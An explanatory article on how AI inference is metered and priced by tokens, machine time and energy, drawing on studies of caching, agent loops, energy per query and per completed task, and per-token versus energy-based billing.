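# Metering AI inference by tokens, time and energy: how compute budgets constrain and govern model use

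## What is counted when an AI model runs?

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to produce output. Training is the earlier process that sets the model's internal parameters, or weights. A company trains a given model once but runs it every time someone asks a chatbot a question or gives an automated coder a piece of software to work on. Each run uses three things that can be counted: text, in units called tokens; time on accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic of neural networks; and electricity. Providers charge by these counts, and customers use them to set spending limits. The counts are also relevant to whether a government could track or restrict the use of AI.

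### Tokens

A language model reads and produces text as sequences of tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. A program first cuts the input text into these tokens. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens equal about 75 English words. The ratio differs in other languages.

The count also depends on the model. Unlike joules, tokens are not a standard unit, because each developer decides how its models divide text. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it changed this division and estimated that the same input would come to roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. Willison's *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* quotes this estimate and provides a tool for checking it.

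Input tokens are everything the model receives with a request, and the user's question is often the smallest part. *Token Economics* (Storment, 2026), an article for an industry body concerned with technology spending, lists standing instructions, retrieved documents, conversation history and tool descriptions among the other inputs. Output tokens are what the model generates. For many recent models these include reasoning tokens, which the model produces while working towards an answer and which the customer often never sees. A sample usage record in OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* shows 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens. Of the output tokens, 1,024 were reasoning, which leaves 162, or about 120 words, for the visible answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both bill the hidden tokens as output. If a request reaches its output limit before any visible text appears, the customer pays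 but receives no answer.

### Prefill, decode and batching

A server handles a request in two phases. In the first, prefill, the model processes all the input tokens in parallel. For each token it computes intermediate results called keys and values, which the server stores in memory in a KV cache for use in processing later tokens. Prefill ends by producing the first token of the answer, so a longer prompt delays the start of the answer. In the second phase, decode, the model generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, using the latest token and the stored keys and values to produce the next. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes one prefill pass and 499 decode steps.

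Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it runs. Decode does little arithmetic per step but has to fetch the model's weights and the KV cache from memory every time, so memory bandwidth limits its speed, as *PrefixBench-H100* (2026), a study of one widely used Nvidia chip, explains.

Decode leaves much of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle, so a server can batch requests, carrying out the same step for many of them at once. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a two-GPU server running Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model. As the request rate rose from 1 to 16 per second, output rose from 401 to 1,494 tokens per second, while GPU power draw rose only from 662 to 802 watts. Part of the gain reflects more work arriving, but the same server produced only about 48 tokens per second when it worked on one mathematics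 problem at a time. How much of a machine one request takes up therefore depends heavily on how many other requests the machine is serving at that moment, which the customer cannot know.

### Caching

The server can also keep a KV cache after the request that created it has finished. If a later request begins with the same text, the server loads the stored values and skips that part of prefill. vLLM, a common open-source serving program, divides each prompt into blocks, by default of 16 tokens, and reuses any stored block that matches. When space runs out, it discards the least recently used blocks first. The match must be exact from the first token onwards, and only the identical model can use the stored values. *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) proposes to loosen the same-model restriction.

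Input tokens that the server recovers in this way are called cached input tokens. For its recent models, OpenAI charges at most a tenth of the ordinary input rate to read them, after a surcharge to store them. Caching also saves time, mainly on long prompts. In a test reported in OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, caching made requests 7% faster at 1,024 tokens and cut the wait for the first token by 67% at 150,000 or more.

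Providers report cached tokens differently, which can mislead anyone comparing bills. If a customer asks a 50-token question about a 200,000-token document already in the cache, Anthropic shows 50 in its "input tokens" field and lists the cached tokens in a separate field, so the customer has to add the two to get the total of 200,050. OpenAI's input count includes the cached tokens, so the customer has to subtract them to find out how many were new.

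### The agent loop

Caching matters most for agents. An agent is a model run in a loop that calls tools, such as a web search or a command on a computer, and feeds the results back to itself. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent software combines a person's instruction with standing instructions and tool descriptions and sends it all to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the software runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and sends everything to the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message. One instruction can lead to hundreds of calls.

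Each call carries the full history, because the model retains nothing from one call to the next. If the first prompt has S tokens, each round adds d tokens, and the agent makes N calls, the total input is

N × S + d × N(N − 1) / 2

and the second term grows with the square of the number of calls. Take an agent that starts with 10,000 tokens, adds 1,000 per round and makes 50 calls. Its last prompt is 59,000 tokens long, roughly a short novel, but the meter shows 1,725,000 input tokens for the whole task.

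With perfect caching, the server would process only 59,000 of those tokens afresh and read the other 1,666,000 from storage. Bolin therefore describes the cost of running the model as linear when the cache works and quadratic when it does not. That is true of the prefill work, but cached tokens are still counted, and billed at a reduced rate, so the token count grows quadratically either way. The cache is easy to lose, because switching models mid-task or changing the list of tools alters the start of the prompt. An early version of Codex missed the cache because it listed some tools in an inconsistent order.

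A model can take in only a fixed maximum number of tokens per call, called its context window. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. This reduces the input to every later call, but the first call after the replacement can reuse less of the cache.

### Time and energy

The time an AI model takes can be measured in at least three ways. Elapsed time runs from sending a request to receiving the last token, including any wait in a queue. Accelerator time is the number of chips multiplied by the time they are in use. Two GPUs busy for ten seconds use 20 accelerator-seconds, which the server may have divided among many requests. An agent's working time is the part of elapsed time in which the model is generating or a tool is running. It excludes waits for a person's approval, for a busy server or for a usage limit to reset.

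For an agent, the three measures can differ widely. In the coding tasks that Luo and colleagues ran, the two GPUs together drew about 800 watts while the model was generating and about 150 watts while tools ran and the GPUs were nearly idle. An agent that spends most of an hour running software tests may log an hour of working time but only a few minutes of accelerator time.

Energy is often confused with power, the rate at which equipment uses energy. The watt is a unit of power equal to one joule per second, while the joule and the watt-hour are units of energy. A one-watt device uses one watt-hour in an hour, so 1 watt-hour equals 3,600 joules. A server that draws 1,000 watts for half an hour uses 500 watt-hours. The energy figure for a model call also depends on whether it covers the chip alone, the whole server or the building.

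### Meters, prices, rate limits and budgets

A meter counts the tokens, seconds or joules used, and a price converts that count into money. Neither limits use. A rate limit caps use per minute, hour or week, and a budget caps cumulative use. A budget may be set in tokens or hours, or in dollars, in which case the amount of use it allows also depends on the price.

Anthropic's *Rate limits*, its documentation for business customers, describes both rate limits and spend limits. The rate limits cap requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, and the allowance refills continuously. The spend limits cap the monthly bill, at $500 for customers on the lowest standard tier, and Anthropic refuses further requests from a customer who reaches the cap until the next month begins. A rate limit alone only weakly restrains total use. At the lowest standard limit listed for Claude Opus 5.5, 400,000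 output tokens per minute, a customer could generate more than 17 billion tokens in a 30-day month.

Cached input shows why it helps to distinguish metering, pricing and rate limits. Anthropic and OpenAI both meter cached tokens and sell them at a discount. But OpenAI counts them in full towards its per-minute limits, while Anthropic by default does not count them. An Anthropic customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens per minute and 80% of its input in the cache can therefore send 10 million per minute.

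Developers can also set a maximum output length for each request, but an agent that makes hundreds of requests can stay within that limit every time while its total use keeps growing.

### Who can read which meter

The customer sees the token counts that the provider returns with each response and can measure how long the response takes, but does not normally see accelerator time or energy. A customer who buys AI inside another company's software may not see token counts either; Storment notes that a growing share of spending goes to subscriptions that hide them.

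The provider can count every token, and whoever runs the servers can also measure their energy use. Luo and colleagues read energy counters for the GPUs, CPUs and memory, and a sensor that reports the whole server's power. These instruments only give totals for the equipment, so the provider has to estimate how much energy one request in a batch of twenty used.

The operator of the data centre, sometimes a separate company, measures the power entering the building and the power reaching the computing equipment. Dividing the first by the second gives power usage effectiveness (PUE), which the operator can calculate without token counts. *Position* (2026), a paper on inference as the conversion of energy into tokens, gives an industry average PUE of about 1.56 and values below 1.1 for the best sites. The electricity utility has less detail, since its meter records what the site draws from the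 grid and cannot separate inference from training or cooling.

The table below is an illustration based on one request, an average problem from a mathematics competition that Luo and colleagues gave to their two-GPU server with reasoning switched on. The token and energy figures are theirs, and the times follow from the server's speed of about 48 tokens per second. The server ran no other requests at the same time, so the time and energy are much higher than on a busy commercial service.

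| Meter | Reading for one request | Who could read it on a commercial service |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10,506 output tokens, reasoning included | Customer and provider |
| Elapsed time | About 220 seconds | Customer and provider |
| Accelerator time | About 440 GPU-seconds (two GPUs) | Whoever runs the server |
| Energy, whole server | 313,200 joules, or 87 watt-hours | Whoever runs the server |

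## How much energy does a model call use, and how is it measured?

Answering the competition maths problem in the table above used 87 watt-hours. Google puts a typical text prompt to its Gemini chatbot at 0.24 watt-hours, about 360 times less. Both figures can be right, because the maths answer was unusually long and ran alone on the server, and the two figures cover different equipment. To compare energy figures, a reader needs to know how much text the model produced, how busy the machine was and what the measurement included.

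### Power, time and tokens

The usual formula is

energy per token = average power within the measurement boundary × time ÷ tokens processed in that time

The measurement boundary is the equipment whose energy use a figure includes. Multiplying a server's energy use by the facility's power usage effectiveness (PUE) adds the electricity used for cooling and lost in power delivery.

For example, at 16 requests per second, the two-GPU server that Luo and colleagues tested drew 1,375 watts and produced 1,494 output tokens per second. That is 1,375 joules per second, so each token used 1,375 ÷ 1,494 = 0.92 joules. The GPUs drew only 802 of those watts, so an analyst who read only the GPU counters would report 0.54 joules. In a facility with a PUE of 1.1, the full server's 0.92 joules would rise to 1.01, and at the industry average of about 1.56 it would rise to 1.44. A 500-token answer would therefore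 use between 0.07 and 0.20 watt-hours, depending only on how much of the server and facility the analyst counts.

Energy per token also depends on which tokens are counted. Luo and colleagues divide energy by output tokens, although the server also uses energy to process prompts. On this measure, a request with a long document and a one-line answer has a very high energy per token.

### Metering the hardware

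Luo and colleagues read their server's component counters ten times a second and its whole-server sensor once a second. Processor power readings from two separate instruments agreed to within 0.6%, but they had no external meter at the plug to check the total.

Such counters are imperfect. Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*, note that the counters in AMD processors estimate energy from a power model and that Nvidia's GPU sensors sample power only intermittently. They therefore compare systems only on the same machine, where the same error should affect both.

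Measuring energy per prompt is harder for a large provider, because it runs many models on many machines with varying demand. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google did it for Gemini. Google listed every model behind the chatbot, including the smaller ones that sort and route prompts, and identified the machines assigned to each. For each machine, it multiplied the power, read at the power supply, by the hours assigned to the model and by the site's PUE. It then divided the total by the number of prompts over at least a day. The result includes the electricity used by machines kept idle for surges in demand, which a laboratory benchmark misses.

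### Calculating without a meter

Outsiders have no access to these instruments, so they have to calculate energy use. One approach, used by Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026) in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, is to multiply the number of arithmetic operations by the energy per operation, multiply the number of bits read from memory by the energy of moving each bit, and add the two. For Nvidia's H100 chip, they use 0.52 trillionths of a joule per operation and 11.68 trillionths per bit.

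At the rate of six operations per parameter used by Vartziotis and colleagues, the arithmetic for one token in a model with 24 billion parameters uses about 0.07 joules. Reading all the weights from memory once, at 16 bits per parameter, uses about 4.5 joules. Most of the energy therefore goes to moving data, and the energy per token depends mostly on how many tokens share each reading of the weights. Vartziotis and colleagues fitted each token's share to published measurements and put it at a tenth for a model of this size, which reduces the 4.5 joules to 0.45 before further corrections. Their figures cover only the GPU, and they present them as approximations for comparing designs.

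Another approach estimates energy use from a server's power draw and the speed at which it produces text. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka et al., 2025) assumes a server with eight H100 chips running at around 70% of its maximum 10.2 kilowatts. It takes the server's speed from Nvidia's benchmarks, applies a PUE of mostly 1.05 to 1.40, and simulates 10,000 queries with varying answer lengths. *Benchmarking Energy, Water, and Carbon Footprint of LLM Inference* (Jegham, 2025) infers the hardware behind 30 commercial models from public data on how fast they respond. This method is limited because response speed alone does not show how many requests a machine is serving at once.

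The load on a model can change the measured energy per query by more than a factor of ten. Oviedo and colleagues list two benchmark results for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. One benchmark sent the model a single request at a time and measured 1.72 watt-hours per query. The other used a realistic load and measured 0.04 watt-hours, counting only GPU energy.

### Published figures for one query

Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt is for May 2025, and Elsworth and colleagues published it that August. The accelerators used 0.14 watt-hours, the host processors and memory 0.06, idle reserve machines 0.02 and facility overhead 0.02. The figure excludes training, the network between the user and the data centre, and the user's own device. Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a figure of 0.10 watt-hours, which counts only the accelerators in the tenth of data centres that used the least energy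 per prompt.

Google's median energy per prompt is the average for one model, not the median of individual prompts. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and reported the figure for the model that handled the 50th-percentile prompt. They chose this method because a few prompts with very long text, or run on underused machines, would distort a mean. The method is reasonable for describing a typical prompt, but the figure stays the same however much energy heavier models use, as long as they handle fewer than half of the prompts. Total electricity use depends on the mean, which Google did not publish.

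Google says its energy use per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of machines. If Google moved the median prompt to a smaller model during that year, that alone would have lowered the figure.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours (quoted in Willison, 2025). Altman gave no method or measurement boundary, as Elsworth and colleagues point out, so the similarity between his figure and Google's is weak evidence that either is accurate.

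Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft estimate that large models use a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query for ordinary answers of around 300 tokens. Half of their simulated queries fell between 0.16 and 0.60 watt-hours. For long reasoning outputs of around 5,000 tokens, the median was 3.91 watt-hours, about 13 times as much. They argue that ignoring batching made earlier public estimates, several of them above 1 watt-hour, 4 to 20 times too high. A widely cited 2023 estimate put a ChatGPT query at about 3 watt-hours.

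Oviedo and colleagues' median energy per query, like Google's, is lower than the average. They estimate that a billion ordinary queries a day use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 watt-hours per query, more than twice their median. Part of the difference comes from a 31% allowance for uneven demand, spare machines and networking, and the rest comes from long answers. If a tenth of the queries were long reasoning queries, the daily total would rise to 1.7 gigawatt-hours.

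| Source | Watt-hours | Query | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 | Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | Whole facility, with idle machines |
| Elsworth and colleagues | 0.10 | Same, in the most efficient data centres | Accelerators only |
| Altman | 0.34 | Average ChatGPT query, 2025 | Not stated |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 | Median ordinary answer from a large model | Busy server, plus facility overhead |
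| Oviedo and colleagues | 3.91 | Median long reasoning output | Busy server, plus facility overhead |
| Jegham | 0.42 | Short query to OpenAI's GPT-4o | Outside estimate |

In late 2026 journalists were still quoting the 2025 figures from Google and Altman. TechRadar's *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* notes that no independent party has verified Google's data. Sustainability reports don't provide the missing data because they have no separate line for AI, researcher Eric Masanet says in Marketplace's *California wants receipts on AI’s impact on climate change* (2026).

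Newer figures come from an outside organization, the Sustainable AI Group, where Nidhal Jegham now works. It estimates that an ordinary conversation uses 2.8 watt-hours with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1.36 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to VTC News' *Chatbot AI nào phát thải lớn nhất?*, a Vietnamese account of reporting by Bloomberg. For a multi-step task lasting one to two hours, the estimates rise to 76.2 and 42.7 watt-hours. The developers did not respond to Bloomberg's questions about the results.

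Estimates for agents vary even more, partly because there is no agreed unit of work. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* multiplies the token counts in one person's logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by published energy factors. The median session is estimated at about 600 watt-hours, with a range from 250 to 1,200 because it is uncertain whether reading a cached token takes 1% or 25% of the energy of processing a new one. Cached tokens make up most of what a long-running agent reads, so a small error in that percentage changes the total substantially. The ordinary-query figures of Oviedo and colleagues are of little use here because they assume 500 input tokens and leave out tool use.

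### An agent on a two-GPU server

Luo and colleagues avoided these assumptions by metering an agent directly. They ran the same open model on the same server for three kinds of work: repairing software bugs in 50 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, solving maths problems, and answering chat requests at increasing rates. In the agent and maths runs, the model handled one request at a time. In the table below, the agent's output speed and the power for the maths problems were calculated from the other figures.

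| Work | Whole-server power (watts) | Output tokens per second | Joules per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, one task at a time | 1,406 | about 24 | 58.4 |
| One maths problem at a time | about 1,430 | about 48 | 29.8 |
| Chat, 1 request per second | 1,185 | 401 | 2.96 |
| Chat, 4 requests per second | 1,327 | 1,158 | 1.15 |
| Chat, 16 requests per second | 1,375 | 1,494 | 0.92 |

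The server drew roughly the same power in every row, but the number of tokens it produced per second varied about 60-fold. That variation accounts for almost all of the difference in energy per token.

The agent used about 63 times as much energy per output token as the busy chat server. Luo and colleagues give three reasons for this. A lone agent offers nothing to batch, its prompts grow with every turn, and the GPUs wait while tools run. The maths problems involved no tools and no growing conversation, yet they used 32 times as much energy per token as the chat server. This suggests that the lack of batching accounts for most of the gap, and that the agent's long prompts and tool calls add roughly another factor of two. Waiting for tools seems to matter least. The GPUs averaged 785 watts during the agent's work, close to the 800 watts they drew while generating and far above the 150 they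 drew while tools ran. If that average covers the whole run, the GPUs were waiting for only a few per cent of the time.

Energy per turn generally rose as a task went on, while power stayed level. Later turns took longer because the model had more text to read, so Luo and colleagues suggest shortening the agent's history to save energy. A whole repair task used 2,989 kilojoules (830 watt-hours) on average. The 63-fold gap applies to a private server running one agent. It probably overstates the energy agents use on a large commercial service, which would batch their calls with other customers' requests.

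The GPUs accounted for only 55% to 59% of the server's power in all three kinds of work. During the agent's tasks, the processors took 24%, the memory 1%, and fans, power conversion and other components the remaining 19%. A GPU-only figure for this server would need to be multiplied by 1.7 to 1.8 to cover the whole machine. This server had two powerful processors for only two GPUs, and the ratio may differ in a server with more GPUs per processor. However, Luo and colleagues cite an earlier study that also found a GPU share of about 60%.

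The researchers also compared the model with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, it generated 75% more tokens per problem on a hard set of competition problems and 21% more on an easier set, but energy per token changed by less than 0.4%. Reasoning therefore raises the energy of an answer by making it longer, since reasoning tokens use about the same energy as other output tokens on the same machine. These figures measure energy per problem whether or not the model got the answer right, so they don't show whether reasoning is worth the extra energy.

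For chat, energy per token fell by a factor of 3.2 as the rate rose from 1 to 16 requests per second, with most of the drop coming by 4 requests per second. An operator can therefore save a lot of energy by concentrating work on fewer, busier machines, though beyond a certain load, further requests save little more.

### Capping a chip's power

An operator can also cap the power each GPU draws. Unlike an energy budget, a power cap does not limit total energy use, because a capped chip can keep running indefinitely. The cap saves energy per token only if it lowers power by a larger percentage than it lowers speed.

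Luo and colleagues tried caps from 300 to 600 watts per GPU. When the model solved one maths problem at a time, each GPU drew only about 420 watts, so the caps of 500 and 600 watts had no effect. A cap of 400 watts reduced power without slowing the model, because memory bandwidth limits the speed of decode. At 300 watts, the GPUs slowed sharply and output fell by a factor of 3.1. Energy per token rose to 2.5 times its level at 400 watts, because the processors and fans drew nearly as much power as before while each token took about three times as long.

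For chat at 4 requests per second, by contrast, the 300-watt cap gave the lowest energy per token in the test, 1.17 joules against 1.22 at 400 watts. That 4% advantage may just be variation between runs, since the same server used 1.15 joules at this request rate in the main chat experiment. The best cap evidently depends on the workload, and setting it too low for a workload can more than double its energy use.

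### Energy per completed task

Energy per token can be a poor guide to how much energy an agent will need to finish a job. A system that uses less energy per token can still use more overall if it needs more tokens, or if it fails and has to start again.

Abkin and colleagues tested this with quantization, a common technique that stores a model's weights with fewer bits, which saves memory and usually energy. They compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of two open models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Devstral Small 2, on 29 agent tasks that a program could check, ranging from a database query to repairing faults in a software library. They measured the energy used by the processors and the GPU, excluding memory, fans and power-supply losses, and attributed the energy of failed attempts to the successful ones.

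Their two measures are related as follows:

energy per completed task = energy per token × tokens per completed task × (energy of the whole task ÷ energy of the model calls)

The last term is the energy used while tools run or the machine is idle. It mattered little in most of the experiments, so the comparison depended on whether the 4-bit model's lower energy use per token offset the extra tokens it needed.

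The 4-bit version used 6% to 16% less energy per token on average, a saving that is cancelled if it generates 6% to 19% more tokens. On the larger version of a task that asked the agent to summarise sales by type of customer, the 4-bit model used 14% less energy per token but generated 59% more tokens, and it used 29% more energy per completed task. Both models ran the same database query and reached the correct answer in all ten attempts. But in six of its ten attempts, the 4-bit model left out a closing brace when it submitted the answer, so the software rejected the submission and the model had to send it again.

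Such reversals were less common than a first count suggested. Abkin and colleagues ran all 29 tasks in three experiments: Qwen with tight limits on turns and text, Qwen with looser limits, and Devstral with looser limits. The version with the lower energy per token used more energy per completed task on 8 to 10 tasks in each experiment, but the researchers found that chance alone would produce 5 to 9 such reversals. Only three reversals per experiment were larger than the variation between runs. In those, the extra energy per completed task was a median of 66%, and the worst case used 3.5 times as much. When the researchers identified reversals in half of the runs and checked them against the other half, the extra energy for Qwen fell to a median of 31% to 45%, and only two of five reversals for Devstral appeared again.

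Averaged over all tasks, the 4-bit version used 17% more energy per completed task in the first experiment and 8% less in the other two. The finding therefore supports measuring energy use on one's own tasks but gives no general reason to prefer 8-bit models. It also depends on software that rejects badly formed tool calls, and repairing them automatically would probably remove some of the reversals.

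Failure has a larger effect on energy use in long and difficult tasks. An agent that succeeds in half of its attempts uses, on average, the energy of two attempts for each completed task, and one that succeeds in a quarter uses the energy of four. Energy per token doesn't account for failed attempts, and it can fall when a system writes longer output, because the energy used to read the prompt is spread over more tokens. It can also mislead in comparisons between models. VTC News reports that Jegham found Anthropic's Claude Sonnet generates nearly 60% more tokens than the larger Claude Opus, which narrows the smaller model's energy advantage.

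The limits placed on an agent can also change the ranking. On nine software-repair tasks with tight limits, the 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen each completed 28 repairs in about 90 attempts. When Abkin and colleagues allowed more turns and more text, the 4-bit version completed 45 and the 8-bit version 26. Nearly half of the 4-bit version's gain came from one task, which it completed in nine of ten attempts, taking about 30 turns each. On the same task, the 8-bit version ran until it reached a limit, after about 220 turns per attempt, and never succeeded. Across the nine tasks, the 4-bit version used about 29% less energy per completed repair than the 8-bit version, but the margin of error includes no difference.

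## Why do the token bill, the machine time and the energy of the same work disagree?

A company that sells inference can charge by the token, the machine-hour or the kilowatt-hour. The bills differ because a server costs almost the same to run for an hour however many tokens it produces. A provider that charges by the token pays for idle hardware and keeps the savings when its machines become more efficient, at least until competitors force prices down. If the customer rents the machine by the hour, the customer pays for the idle time and keeps the savings. With energy pricing, who pays for idle time and who keeps the savings depend on how the provider divides a machine's electricity among the requests it is serving.

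The two-GPU server that Luo and colleagues measured shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a customer could pay $3 per million output tokens, $6 an hour to rent the whole server, or $5 for each kilowatt-hour the server draws. The first two prices are hypothetical, and the third is what one commercial service charges. The table gives the cost of a million output tokens under each price, excluding any charge for input.

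| Work on the server | Output tokens per second | Token price | Hourly rent | Energy price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 16 requests per second | 1,494 | $3.00 | $1.12 | $1.28 |
| Chat, 1 request per second | 401 | $3.00 | $4.16 | $4.11 |
| One maths problem at a time | about 48 | $3.00 | about $35 | about $41 |
| Coding agent, one task at a time | about 24 | $3.00 | about $69 | about $81 |

The hourly and energy bills stay within 20% of each other. The server draws nearly the same power in every row, so $5 per kilowatt-hour comes to $6 to $7 an hour. The token bill doesn't depend on how busy the server is. A provider that paid this rent and charged $3 would make money on the busy chat server and lose heavily on the lone agent. In practice, it would recover some of that loss through input charges, which are high for agents.

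### What a token price covers

Providers usually list separate prices for new input, cached input and output. *Position* collects list prices per million tokens from late April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 for input and $25 for output, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $1.76 and $3.51. Across the 11 entries, output costs about two to six times as much as input.

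Decode takes more machine time per token than prefill, but prices also reflect commercial decisions. Until the end of May, DeepSeek sold V4-Pro output at a promotional $0.88, a quarter of the regular price. The energy used per token presumably did not change when the promotion ended.

The price of cached input matters most for agents. Take an agent that makes 50 calls and adds 2,000 tokens to its history each time. Because each call resends the history, the provider bills

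2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 input tokens

for 100,000 new ones. If cached input costs a tenth of the ordinary price, the 2,450,000 repeated tokens count as 245,000, and the whole task counts as 345,000. At $5 per million, the input costs $1.73 instead of $12.75, before any surcharge for storing the cache.

Even at the discount, repeated text makes up 71% of this input bill. An agent that makes 100 calls instead of 50 pays for the equivalent of 1,190,000 tokens, about 3.4 times as much for twice the new text. If the server has discarded the stored history by the 40th call, the customer pays full price for 78,000 old tokens, which adds about 20% to the cost of the task.

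The discount on repeated tokens does not measure the energy saved. Skeptical Science gives a range of 1% to 25% for the energy a repeated token uses relative to a new one. At those rates, the 2,450,000 repeated tokens in the example use as much energy as 24,500 to 612,500 new tokens, but they cost as much as 245,000.

Some services charge in other units. Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, shows customers a unit price for each model but still bills in "neurons", a unit of its own (Cloudflare, *Pricing*). Roboflow, which runs image-recognition models, charges a fixed amount per image for most models, regardless of image size or running time (Roboflow, *Pricing*), so it bears the cost of a slow run. For vision language models, which can write answers of any length, it charges by running time, so the customer bears that cost.

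### Price per token and cost per task

What a buyer ultimately pays for is finished work, and its cost depends on three things:

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

The calculation has to be done separately for new input, cached input and output. Extra tokens or failed attempts can outweigh a lower list price, just as they can outweigh lower energy use per token.

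Anthropic's models come close to this point. In the April 2026 price list, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $15 per million output tokens, 40% less than Claude Opus 4.6. Jegham's group estimates that Sonnet generates nearly 60% more tokens than Opus. If that ratio holds for these versions, Sonnet costs about $24 for work that costs $25 with Opus, a saving of only 4%. Sonnet would cost more per successful task if it succeeded in 85% of attempts and Opus in 90%. This calculation covers only output tokens, and an agent's input tokens could change the result in either direction.

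The cost of a task can also rise while the price per token stays the same. After Anthropic changed how Claude Opus 4.7 splits text into tokens, the same input could cost up to 35% more.

*Position* reports that the price per token of models equivalent to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, has nevertheless fallen sharply since that year, while total token use has grown even faster. That would mean total spending has risen. Lower prices probably encouraged some of the extra use, but these two trends alone don't show how much. Many buyers also moved to reasoning models and agents, which use far more tokens per task than a GPT-4 chat did, so the falling price of GPT-4-level models is a poor guide to their bills.

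Buyers with large, repetitive jobs can cut the cost per task much further by calling the model less often. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could build cheap replacements for themselves. Each agent received millions of unlabelled items and had 5 million weighted tokens and 10 hours to answer every one. It could write a program, train a small model or combine the two. Cached input counted as a tenth of new input, and output counted double.

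One task was to judge how well 2.62 million products matched shoppers' searches. Sonthalia and colleagues estimate that asking Claude Opus 5 about every product-search pair would cost $17,273. Working as an agent, Opus 5 completed the task for $26.28, about 657 times less, but its quality score fell from 0.609 to 0.499 on a scale from 0 to 1. Overall, in 48 of 60 runs, the agent's answers were clearly worse than those the same model gave when asked about items one at a time.

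More expensive runs did not reliably give better results either. Averaged over three tasks, Opus 5 closed 42% of the gap between uninformative answers and perfect ones and cost $29.02 per run. GLM 5.3 Flash, a small model from the Chinese company Z.ai, closed 39% for $0.81. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol closed only 6% for $11.73. With two runs per model on each task, small differences between models mean little, but these differences in cost are large.

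The factor of 657 also compares only token costs. Each agent had a dedicated GPU for up to 10 hours, but the cost formula that Sonthalia and colleagues use counts only the tokens spent on the language model. Most agents built tools that ran without calling the language model, so part of the work moved to hardware that the formula leaves out. Including 10 hours of GPU rental would reduce the saving considerably, though it would still be very large.

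### Machine time

A customer who rents or reserves accelerators pays for the hours even when the machines are idle, so the cost per token depends on how fast they produce tokens. In the example above, renting the server for $6 an hour is cheaper than paying $3 per million output tokens only if the customer can keep it producing more than about 560 tokens per second, which takes between one and four chat requests per second.

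Customers who rent machines by the hour benefit directly from anything that speeds up the work. A better cache or a more compact model lets them run more requests in the same hour, without waiting for a provider to lower its prices. But they also pay while an agent waits for software tests to finish, when a customer billed by the token pays nothing.

Idle hardware also uses electricity, but renting it costs far more. The *Power Model Reference* for vLLM Semantic Router, a tool that directs requests to models, lists an Nvidia H100 chip as drawing 300 watts when idle and about 600 when busy. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for an idle day costs about 72 cents, while the rent is $72 at the example's rate of $3 per GPU-hour.

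Time-based billing can hide large differences in energy use between customers. In a tutorial on a 2025 energy-cost model, rainyforest23 compares an image-recognition model and an ordinary web server, each allotted the same processor cores, memory and GPU. Their energy use differed by a factor of up to 11. If both customers pay for the allotment, the web server's owner helps pay for the other customer's electricity, though the sums are small at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

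### Paying by the kilowatt-hour

Neuralwatt, which sells software that manages the power use of AI servers, opened a hosted inference service in March 2026 that charges a flat $5 per kilowatt-hour for every model. The company describes this as the first energy-based pricing for inference, and also offers billing per token (Neuralwatt, 2026). At the 10 cents per kilowatt-hour assumed above, electricity accounts for about 2% of the price. The rest has to cover hardware, staff and profit, so the company is in effect selling machine time and using electricity to measure it.

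Neuralwatt argues that token prices hide what a request uses. Its *Scaling AI Responsibly* (2026) says that energy pricing rewards customers for choosing leaner models and writing better prompts. A flat rate also lets customers compare models in one unit, without a separate price list for each. In June, Neuralwatt (2026) added a carbon figure to each response, based on live electricity grid data. The company says its inference volume has doubled every month since launch, but gives no starting figure.

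Energy billing requires a rule for dividing a shared machine's electricity among requests. According to the PyPI page for *llm-neuralwatt*, an unofficial plugin, Neuralwatt returns each response with its energy in joules and kilowatt-hours, average power, duration, an "attribution method" and an "attribution ratio". The ratio is presumably the share of a machine's energy that Neuralwatt assigns to the request. Neuralwatt publishes its method separately.

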